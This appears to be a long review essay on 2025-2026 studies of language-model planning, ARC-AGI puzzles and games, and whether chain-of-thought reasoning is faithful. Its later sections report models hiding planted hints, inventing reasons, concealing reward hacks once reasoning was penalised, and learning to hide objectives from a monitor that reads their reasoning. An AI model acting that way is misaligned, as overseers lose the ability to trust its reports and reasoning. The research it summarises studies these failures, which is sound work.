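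The conventional planners use one processor core and 8 gibibytes of memory and typically solve a problem in seconds, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 gibibytes of memory on specialised chips. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning when the names were random and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, which may have caused some of its failures on the disguised problems.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also failed on 115 problems with ordinary names, and a user without a validator could not easily have told which ones. A sound conventional planner may run out of time before finding a plan, but it doesn't return a wrong one. Kambhampati's advice to check a model's plans with other software is therefore still good, although his group's claim that models can't plan by themselves no longer holds for the best models.

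### Recognising a disguised problem

The 360 problems were new, but the eight domains were not, so a model that recognised a disguised domain could use what it had learned about that domain in training. Corrêa and colleagues checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning for signs of this. The model consistently identified four of the domains and never identified the other four. For example, it recognised Sokoban from a set of seemingly meaningless rules that described pushing boxes around a grid.

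| Domain | Recognised? | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | Yes | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Floortile (painting tiles) | Yes | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Sokoban | Yes | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Transport (deliveries) | Yes | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches) | No | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Miconic (lift) | No | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | No | 31 | 16 | 15 |
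| Spanner (tightening nuts) | No | 30 | 45 | 44 |

The model's total fell by seven both in the domains it recognised, from 104 to 97, and in those it didn't, from 141 to 134. If recognition explained the high score with random names, the model should have lost more in the domains it didn't recognise.

This is good evidence but not conclusive, because a model might recognise a domain without writing that it has. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues also point out in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) that Google's public interface returns only a summary of Gemini's reasoning.

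Recognising Sokoban when its names have been replaced with random strings is an achievement in itself, because the model can identify the game only by how its rules fit together.

### The renaming study of October 2026

The more recent *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) seems at first to contradict these results. It found that success on Blocksworld fell from 67.5 to 40 per cent when meaningless names replaced the original ones. Its introduction cites PlanBench for the statement that "frontier models solve fewer than 3% of standard PDDL benchmarks", but PlanBench reports that GPT-4, which has not been a frontier model for a long time, solved 34 per cent of its Blocksworld problems.

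The renaming experiment tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 that is not a reasoning model. It could write at most 2,048 tokens per problem, a small fraction of what QwQ-32B typically uses on a disguised problem. Debnath and colleagues make no claim about closed frontier models, which they say they lacked the resources to test.

The experiment's design is still useful. Debnath and colleagues took 40 small problems and renamed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the actions and facts. The problems and their shortest solutions stayed the same, so any real change in the results must come from the names. Qwen solved 27, 25, 19, 15 and 16 of the 40, respectively. It attempted every problem, but with more renaming it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that the rules didn't allow.

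The size of the effect is uncertain because the test used only 40 problems. The 95 per cent interval is 52 to 80 per cent for the first score and 26 to 55 per cent for the last. On separate sets of 40 problems, the same model scored slightly higher in the disguised domain (35 per cent) than in the ordinary one (30 per cent). Debnath and colleagues could not explain this, but the comparison is weaker because the two sets contained different problems.

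Qwen solved 41 per cent fewer problems when all the names were changed. On the competition problems, DeepSeek-R1 also solved 41 per cent fewer, GPT-5 26 per cent fewer and Gemini 3.1 Pro 6 per cent fewer. The October study therefore agrees with the earlier results for weaker models and does not change the result for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Shortest plans

A valid plan may be longer than necessary, so Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues tested whether Gemini 3 Pro finds the shortest one. They used Blocksworld problems in which the solver has to uncover certain blocks in towers, the goal blocks, and stack them in a given order. Removing each block in the way takes two actions, one to lift it off and one to put it down. Each goal block after the first takes two more. In their simplest large problem, seven blocks cover one goal block and three cover the other, so the shortest plan has 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

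Gemini 3 Pro solved 43 of 124 problems across three series of increasingly large problems, 38 of them with the shortest possible plan. Some of its failed plans were far from a solution, such as one with 16 actions for a problem that needed 1,614.

Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that the model did better than conventional planners, but the planners had only 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. The short plans are also less impressive than they look, because every goal block in these three series was in a different tower, so digging out each one in turn and stacking it would automatically give the shortest plan.

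In a fourth series, with two goal blocks in each tower, that method wasted moves. Gemini solved 18 of 50 problems, but only five of its plans were as short as possible, and most of the others were at least a quarter longer than necessary. It seems to have had one good method and kept using it where a better one existed.

They also rewrote the problems as puzzles about moving arrows between the nodes of a graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. In the series where every kind of difficulty increased together, the model solved 14 of 33 problems as graph puzzles and 16 of 33 as block problems. Some of the graph puzzles it solved were larger than any block problem it solved, so the unfamiliar description did not reduce its performance much.

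### Sokoban without the difficult parts

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one careless push can make a puzzle impossible. *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) removed this difficulty by using a straight corridor with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between, so the player only has to keep walking. Even so, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss-120b got worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves.

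Such a corridor can be solved without looking ahead. The models had to write exactly the right number of moves from a drawing with a row of identical blanks, and Monti and colleagues attribute the failures mainly to miscounting. Dai and Fan found the same weakness with rows of identical letters. PDDL, by contrast, gives every square of a Sokoban puzzle its own name, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of the 45 much harder Sokoban puzzles in that form.

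Monti and colleagues then had GPT-5-mini describe the corridor in PDDL and used a conventional planner to find the moves. This helped only modestly, because although the model nearly always wrote valid PDDL, it often described a corridor of the wrong length, and the planner's solution was correct only for that corridor. Kambhampati's proposal has the same limitation, because a validator checks a plan only against the description it receives.

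In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small models to continue lists of random numbers, rather than to solve planning problems of this kind. When the numbers averaged 10, Llama 3.1 8B started its continuation with −1.9 on average, but with 9.4 when the list was its own earlier output. They infer that a model begins with a bias and corrects it as its own text accumulates. If the same happened in planning, the first move would be the least reliable, but they did not test this.

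### What dependence on names shows

Valmeekam and colleagues are too strict in expecting reasoning to survive a change of names. Studdiford and Lupyan found that people rely on familiar content too. Someone who reads "unstack", for example, knows that towers come down from the top and can ignore most of the possible moves. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planner because it never uses the information in names, but nobody would say that it understands blocks better than a person does.

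When random strings replace the names in a planning problem, success is more informative than a drop in score, because a solver that can still produce long valid plans must be using the rules, at least in part. GPT-4 failed this test almost completely, which was a good reason to doubt that it could plan, so it would be unfair to abandon the test now that Gemini 3.1 Pro has passed it.

All eight competition domains were public before the test, so passing doesn't show that the model could plan equally well in a domain unlike any in its training data. Passing also doesn't show that the model searches through alternatives, because a few good general methods may be enough to solve many of these problems.

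None of these studies gave the disguised problems to people. A person faced with "attack", "feast" and "succumb" would probably try to translate them back into something familiar, much as Gemini did with the four domains it recognised.

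## Can models work out a task nobody has explained?

The planning problems came with a goal and a complete list of rules. A task with neither gives a machine no instructions to follow too literally, and a machine that only carries out orders should fail at it. To succeed, a machine has to discover what counts as success and keep track of its progress. Such a task therefore also directly tests whether the machine has a task model.

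The best-known tests of this kind are the three ARC-AGI benchmarks (ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus). The AI researcher François Chollet published the first in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, now runs all three and holds yearly contests.

### Chollet's grid puzzles

Chollet argued that skill at a single task, such as the board game Go, is a poor measure of intelligence, because developers can produce it with enough training. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. Each of his puzzles shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the change and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers shouldn't help, and the examples are too few for statistical learning. The rules use only basic knowledge, such as what an object is or how to count. *The ConceptARC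 Benchmark* (2023) describes one puzzle in which the solver has to extend a line diagonally from an object to a boundary.

Here is a tiny invented puzzle in the same style, with single-row grids. People see coloured squares, but language models usually receive a number for each colour.

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration 1 | 3 5 8 | 5 |
| Demonstration 2 | 4 4 7 9 9 | 7 |
| Demonstration 3 | 9 6 2 | 6 |
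| Test | 2 8 4 | ? |

Most people would say the output is the middle square, so the answer is 8. But a stranger rule also fits all three demonstrations. It takes the colours that appear least often and picks the one with the second-smallest number, or the only one if there is just one. In the first row every colour appears once, and 5 is the second smallest. In the second row only 7 appears once. On the test row this rule gives 4, which is wrong. If the test row had been 1 1 3 6 6, both rules would have given 3, and nobody could have told from the answer which rule the solver had used.

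For years language models solved almost none of these puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0 per cent for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5 per cent for GPT-4o in 2024. Then an early version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has puzzles that take people about five minutes each, up from 30 seconds for the earlier ones. The winner of that year's contest solved 24 per cent of them. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 95.8 per cent as of November 2026.

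The ARC Prize Foundation itself doubts that these scores still measure what Chollet intended. A developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful ones, repeating this millions of times until hardly any puzzle is new to the model. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation (2026) wrote that it believes this has happened, intentionally or not. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of which colour each number stood for. The model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which is ARC's own colour code. This shows that the model had seen a lot of ARC material, but not how much of its score came from that.

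### Right answers from the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute tested whether models solve such puzzles using the rules the designers intended. Their study, *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025), used the 480 puzzles of ConceptARC, an easier collection in which each puzzle tests one concept, such as "inside and outside". Three models had to produce the output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers sorted these rules by hand, along with rules people had written in an earlier study.

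| Solver | Correct grids (%) | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | about 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | about 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55 | about 19 |
| People | 73 | about 7 |

Claude gave the strange rule about the least common colours for a real ConceptARC puzzle about the middle colour, and the rule happened to produce the right answer. Gemini gave a very similar one. In another puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number and remove the first two. This fitted the demonstrations but failed on the test grid.

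An unintended rule is a problem because it will probably fail on the next grid. It isn't exactly a mistake, though, since a few examples always fit more than one rule. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that people need the right answer "for the right reason" to trust these systems.

The difference between o3's 27 per cent and people's 7 per cent is uncertain. People saw pictures, so they couldn't have used the colour numbers, and Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would take the same shortcuts if they had only the numbers. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave for correct grids. Some of those rules were probably unintended. If all of them were, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26 per cent, almost the same as o3's.

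The rule a model states may also differ from what it did. Beger and colleagues found that the grid followed from the accompanying rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined.

When the models received pictures rather than numbers, the score instead understated how often they found the intended rule. o3 produced the correct grid for 29 per cent of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could find the rule and still get the answer wrong.

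Beger and colleagues did not test any newer models, and nobody appears to have published the same check on the leading models of late 2026. The closest follow-up, *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), tested open models, some of them newer, on 1,600 new concept puzzles with ten test grids each. It studied the models' internal representations and did not ask them for rules. The best model got 63.5 per cent of the grids right, but every model got all ten right on less than 24 per cent of the puzzles. So on the puzzles it didn't fully solve, the best model got more than half of the grids right on average. A rule that works for only some grids would produce this pattern, but so would occasional slips in writing out a grid.

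### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the foundation released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The models' prompt begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It includes no explanation of what the shapes are, what the keys do or what counts as winning.

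A player might press a key and see a small block move, then find that grey cells stop it. The player might then notice an outline of the same shape elsewhere on the grid and guess that the block belongs there. If the level ends when the block reaches the outline, the guess was right. The next level then adds something new.

The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", and they rejected levels that random play would win more than once in 10,000 attempts. Later levels combine what earlier ones introduced, so a wrong rule that works on the first level will probably fail by the fourth. Shortcuts are therefore less useful here than in the grid puzzles.

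The foundation reports that people can solve 100 per cent of the games. It had ten people try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them solved, so a typical person may not be able to solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a player needs. If people who complete a level typically take h actions and the model takes a, the model's score for that level is

S = (h / a)²

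with a cap slightly above the human level. A model that takes 20 actions where people take 10 gets 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 gets 1 per cent. Thinking costs nothing, because only moves in the game count. Later levels have more weight. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, so a model that plays the first three levels at the human pace and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent. A score of 60 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a model won 60 per cent of the games, and most people would score well below 100. OpenAI later estimated that the average human tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

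At the release, the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.6, at 0.5 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.4 per cent, although it had kept up with the best conventional planners when given the rules and the goal in writing. That looked like strong support for the old description, since the model could plan well until it had to work out the task for itself.

### The rise to 100 per cent

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 in July 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the foundation's harness, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but it had to work out the game again before each move. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

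OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces old text with a summary instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. (The 7.8 per cent is for a hidden set of harder games, on which OpenAI gave no new figure.)

In September, the foundation tested GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games with two harnesses. Its standard harness carried forward only the notes that the model wrote. The Provider Adapter preserved the model's reasoning between moves and used compaction. The table gives the scores, in per cent, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

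| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |

With the standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little. ARC Prize doesn't explain this. One possibility is that a model without private reasoning does more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

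With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. The median covers only people who completed the level. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected models to keep needing more exploration than people even after they learned to win. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 per game, whereas the human testers received roughly $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished.

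ARC Prize lists GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent in November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra got its 100 per cent with the adapter. With the standard harness it scored 70.3 per cent, and Fable 5.2 led with 81.2. On 4 December, the foundation announced the results of its 2026 contests, whose entries had to run offline. The best scored 91.25 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.56 per cent on ARC-AGI-3.

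Many models that are good at the grid puzzles do badly at the games. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 per cent on the puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55 per cent on the games in ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1 and 5.81 per cent. Inferring a rule from examples someone else has chosen seems to be a different skill from working out which examples to collect.

### Is memory part of the ability?

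The gap between 62.7 and 99.9 per cent started an argument about what the higher score measures. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that the widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 per cent and Sol's 7.8 per cent used scores from two different setups. Astra with the adapter and no reasoning beat Astra with the standard harness and maximum reasoning by 34 points, so the software made more difference than the amount of reasoning.

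The foundation had a good reason to distrust harnesses. Before the release, it hired researchers to build some and showed them only three of the games. With one of these harnesses, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The foundation didn't want to measure the intelligence of the harness's designers. It also argued that its human testers had no tools or preparation, and that a generally intelligent system shouldn't need special handling either.

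Outside teams have since shown how much a harness can raise scores. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness that makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, test the program against what has happened so far and use it to plan. The team reached 99 per cent with two Claude models, but only on the public games, and they used the second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, keeping the better result. NVIDIA (2026) reports that its agent software raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 to 100 per cent, and it credits the design of the whole system.

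Keeping a model's own reasoning is a different kind of help, because the stored text contains only what the model has already seen or worked out about the game. A person who lost her train of thought after every move would also play badly, and we wouldn't count her memory as outside help. OpenAI adds that it trains its models with their reasoning retained, so deleting it tests them under conditions they weren't meant for.

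Chollet largely accepted this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in his reply to OpenAI, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He allowed general settings that any customer can use, provided that testers report the settings and the cost. He conceded that models might be harder to compare if companies use different settings. The foundation now publishes both scores.

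Chollet's distinction is the right one for deciding whether a model can work out an unexplained task. Memory would not help a model that had understood nothing about the game, so the 99.9 per cent result is good evidence that Astra can work out such a task. The 62.7 per cent result measures how well Astra chooses what to write down before it loses everything else. That skill also matters, particularly in long jobs, but it is closer to good note-taking than to understanding the game.

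The comparison with people is harder to interpret because software can keep long stretches of reasoning word for word, while the human testers had no notepad. Astra may have used fewer actions partly because it never had to check something twice.

### What the models wrote down

Astra's notes are the most direct evidence that it had a model of the task. One begins "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and the direction the player is facing. Others list its planned moves in order, in a shorthand Astra invented for the game. In a separate test with a harness that could run code, Astra wrote a program to find its way through a maze. When guards appeared, it added rules for combat, then a model of how the patrols moved. It also wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened.

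These notes cover the state of the game and the remaining steps, which make up most of what a model of the task needs. The network produced the notes and acted on them, although they are stored outside it. Beger and colleagues checked models' rules against the designers' for ConceptARC, but nobody has done this for Astra's rules. However, a wrong rule in a game usually leads to extra moves, and Astra made few extra moves.

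Open models can work in a similar way. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system, built on a Qwen model, that tests a guess about the rules by trying a few actions at a time. It records confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files so that it doesn't test them again. The system scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public leaderboard without any training on the test games. Frieder credits many separate design and training choices, so the score reflects a good deal of human engineering as well as the model's ability.

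Training could explain part of the rise, as it may have with the grid puzzles. ARC Prize warned in March that developers could generate many similar games and train on them, and its account of Astra doesn't discuss whether OpenAI did. The hidden games are deliberately different from the public ones, which makes training for them harder but not impossible.

The games are also easier to work out than most unexplained tasks. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules never vary and their goals are fixed, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. The prompt says that there is something to win, and the end of each level confirms that the model has found the goal. An assistant whose manager says only "deal with the Hendersons" also has to work out the purpose, but without such clear confirmation when she gets it right.

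## Do the written reasoning steps produce the answer?

With the standard harness in ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra kept only the notes it wrote, so the notes must have carried information from one move to the next. When writing a chain of thought, however, a model still has the whole question available and might have been able to work out the answer without the written steps.

A language model's written reasoning steps raise three separate questions: whether writing them makes the answer more accurate, whether the answer depends on what they say, and whether they report how the model reached it. The same questions apply to a pupil who shows her working for a long sum. Writing it down may have helped her get the sum right. If her answer depends on the working, a slip in the third line could make it wrong. She may also have copied the answer from a neighbour and filled in the working afterwards, in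 which case the working doesn't show how she got the answer.

Writing out reasoning steps often raises accuracy, sometimes by a lot. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) tested models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. On the most complex sentences describing implausible events, Claude got 43 per cent of the easy questions right without reasoning and about 92 per cent with it. On equally complex but plausible sentences, its score rose from 81 to about 95 per cent. Reasoning therefore helped Claude most where it couldn't rely on what usually happens, although Gemini and DeepSeek gained more on the plausible sentences. These gains don't show how the steps help.

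### Dots in place of steps

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) replaced the written reasoning steps with rows of dots. They trained small models on problems such as deciding whether any three items in a list add up to zero. The models could solve harder cases when a row of dots separated the question from the answer than when they had to answer immediately.

The dots contain no information about the problem, but each one gives the network another position at which to compute. This helps with work that can be done in parallel, such as checking many groups of three at once, but not when each step needs the result of the one before. When the researchers mixed the dot examples with written solutions whose steps depended on earlier ones, the models gained nothing from dots on lists of 12 or 14 items.

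Larger models can use filler text too. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), filler dots raised DeepSeek V3's score on a two-step problem about letter positions from 61 to 70 per cent. On a problem that required adding two recalled facts, 50 dots raised it only from 21.1 to 24.1 per cent. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect, because what the model computes at each position can depend only on the text up to that point.

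The model can read a written result on its next pass and build on it, which it can't do with a dot. The dots therefore show that part of the benefit of a longer output can be unrelated to its meaning, but not that meaning never matters.

### Training on the wrong steps

Subbarao Kambhampati's group went further and trained models on steps from other problems. In *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025), they trained models with about 380 million parameters to solve mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. A standard search algorithm called A* solved each maze and logged the cells it considered. The group trained three models on 500,000 examples each. The first model's examples contained only mazes and solutions, the second's also included the correct log before each solution, and the third's included the log of a different maze instead. The table gives the percentage of new mazes that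 each model solved.

| Test mazes | No log | Correct log | Log of another maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 |
| Similar, with many short dead ends | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |
| Similar, with long corridors | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 |
| Caves with loops | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 |

The model trained on the wrong logs also wrote wrong logs, none of which was a valid search of the maze it was given. It still did about as well as the model trained on correct logs, and it was the only model that solved a noticeable share of the caves. It must have computed the route internally while writing irrelevant logs.

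This shows that a model can benefit from steps without using their content, but not that the model trained on correct logs ignored its own. To test that, the researchers would have had to alter the log as that model wrote it and see whether its answer changed. On familiar mazes, 97.7 per cent of that model's correct solutions followed a valid log. Valmeekam and colleagues emphasise the exceptions, which do show that a correct solution doesn't require a valid log, but the two usually occurred together.

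Correct solutions followed valid logs less often on harder mazes. In a smaller experiment, only 51.8 per cent did so when the search was longer than any in training. Reinforcement learning could also reduce this share. It raised the accuracy of a model trained on cave-like mazes from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. This could happen because the training rewarded correct solutions whether or not the log was valid.

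Another group at Arizona State University called chain-of-thought reasoning a "brittle mirage" after training small models from scratch to transform strings of letters (*Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, 2025). One operation shifted every letter along the alphabet, and another rotated the letters' positions. The models wrote the intermediate string before the final one. They were almost perfect on combinations of operations they had seen in training but almost always wrong on new combinations. They also failed on strings of unfamiliar length.

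One result shows how a model could write out the operations in the wrong order and still reach the right answer. Shifting the letters and then rotating them gives the same string as rotating them first and then shifting them.

The usual objection is that these experiments say little about large models, and for the mirage study I think it is mostly right.

A model trained on only a handful of letter operations is unlikely to learn a general way of combining them, whereas large models train on a huge variety of problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans for problems written in random strings are evidence against the idea that its skill disappears outside familiar material. Small models allow more controlled experiments because their trainers know exactly which problems are new to them, while nobody outside the companies knows this about a commercial chatbot. For the maze study, Valmeekam and colleagues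 also fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters and got largely consistent results.

### Altering and removing steps

To test larger models directly, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered the steps those models had already written. They made small random changes to the numbers in one step of a mathematics solution, asked the model for its final answer straight after that step, and measured how far the probability of its original answer moved. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in the earlier steps altered too. A step's score is the average of the two changes:

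score = ½ (|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|)

For example, if altering a step lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60 in the first case and from 0.30 to 0.20 in the second, the score is ½ (0.30 + 0.10) = 0.20. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, meaning that altering it changes the probability by half a percentage point or less on average.

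On a standard set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative by this measure, compared with about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, and some were passages in which the model appeared to check its work. In one example, the researchers corrupted the numbers leading up to a correct check, and the model gave the wrong answer despite the check.

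When researchers removed the lower-scoring half of Nemotron3-Super-120B's reasoning steps and had the model answer again, accuracy hardly fell. Removing the highest-scoring steps quickly lowered accuracy, so the answer depended on the content of some steps.

The share of decorative steps probably overestimates how much of the text was useless. An early step may only prepare for later ones. If the problem is hard, the model can't answer correctly straight after that step whether or not its numbers are right, so the step scores close to zero. Testing the step by removing it afterwards has the same weakness, because the later steps already contain its results, even if the model needed the step to reach them.

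A training experiment avoids this problem. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Nemotron3-Nano-30B on solutions with the lower-scoring half of the steps removed. On new problems it then wrote 488 tokens on average instead of 732, and still got 88 per cent right. That is good evidence that about a third of the text had been unnecessary. (The abstract gives the reduction as 66 per cent, but 488 is 67 per cent of 732.)

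### What the steps leave out

Even a step that affects the answer may misrepresent why the model gave it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a planted hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. If a model switched to the hinted option when given the hint, the hint had presumably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25 per cent of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 per cent. Further reinforcement learning on correct answers made Claude mention the hint more often at first, but the rate levelled off below 30 per cent.

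Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mentioned such cues significantly more often than models not trained for reasoning.

Planted hints are artificial, so Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same problem in questions without hints. They asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?", ten times each. In each pair, the right answer is yes to one question and no to the other.

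Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and incorrectly answered no again. Out of 200 attempts at each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. In other pairs of reversed questions, models changed the facts, for example by giving a film a different release date depending on which answer they were supporting.

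Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors matched a general leaning towards yes or no on questions of that type. By this strict measure, GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on 13.49 per cent of pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37 per cent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a short reasoning allowance, on 0.04 per cent, or two pairs. A longer allowance made Claude slightly more often unfaithful, because it invented reasons for a yes or a no on some questions it had previously declined to answer for lack of information.

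The wording of a question might also affect which facts a model recalls. The reasoning would then accurately show how the model reached its answer, but from wrongly recalled facts. Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they found that the models' internal states partly encoded the leaning towards an answer before the reasoning began. This suggests that the reasoning at least sometimes justified an answer the model was already inclined to give.

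People also give unfaithful explanations. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, but they said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position. So an unfaithful explanation doesn't prove that a model can't reason, but it is a reason not to treat the written steps as a record of how the model reached its answer.

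### A penalty for admitting shortcuts

Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning. In October 2026 Google described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacks also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are ways to score well in training without doing the task as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

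Over the run, words associated with shortcuts appeared 61 per cent less often in the reasoning. But solution features that usually indicate a shortcut appeared 26 per cent more often, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

The penalty changed what the model wrote much more than what it did. If the number of shortcuts also increased by 26 per cent, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned would have fallen only from about 89 to 80.

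This was a small run and was not part of any released model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the penalty was calculated without access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is probably why the model stopped mentioning them in the first run.

Before the penalty had any effect, the model mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, far more than the quarter of hints that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned. This may be because a model usually has to work out how to exploit a test, but can follow a professor's hint without working anything out.

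### When a model can't do without the steps

Two studies from 2025 support that explanation. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, the research group METR repeated Anthropic's experiment with harder hints, which a model could use only by working out which answer they pointed to. When a hint was too complex to use without written steps, the models almost always worked through it openly.

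In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguished reasoning steps that rationalise an answer from steps that compute it. They gave models objectives hard enough to require written reasoning, and asked them to hide those objectives from a monitor that read the reasoning. The models could learn to do this, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the monitor.

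Lee's experiments also suggest that the written steps help produce the answer. A model rearranged five items almost perfectly when it wrote out the steps, but nearly always failed without them. In the room-swapping game, dots probably couldn't replace a list of who is in which room after 600 swaps, because the next swap has to be applied to that list.

Most of the evidence that written steps are decorative or misleading comes from problems that a model can answer without them. A model can follow a hint or lean towards "no" without writing out any steps, and a strong model can do part of the work on many school and competition problems without writing it down. The maze models are an exception, since the one trained without logs solved few mazes. But the irrelevant logs gave the network thousands of extra positions in which to compute, as the dots did.

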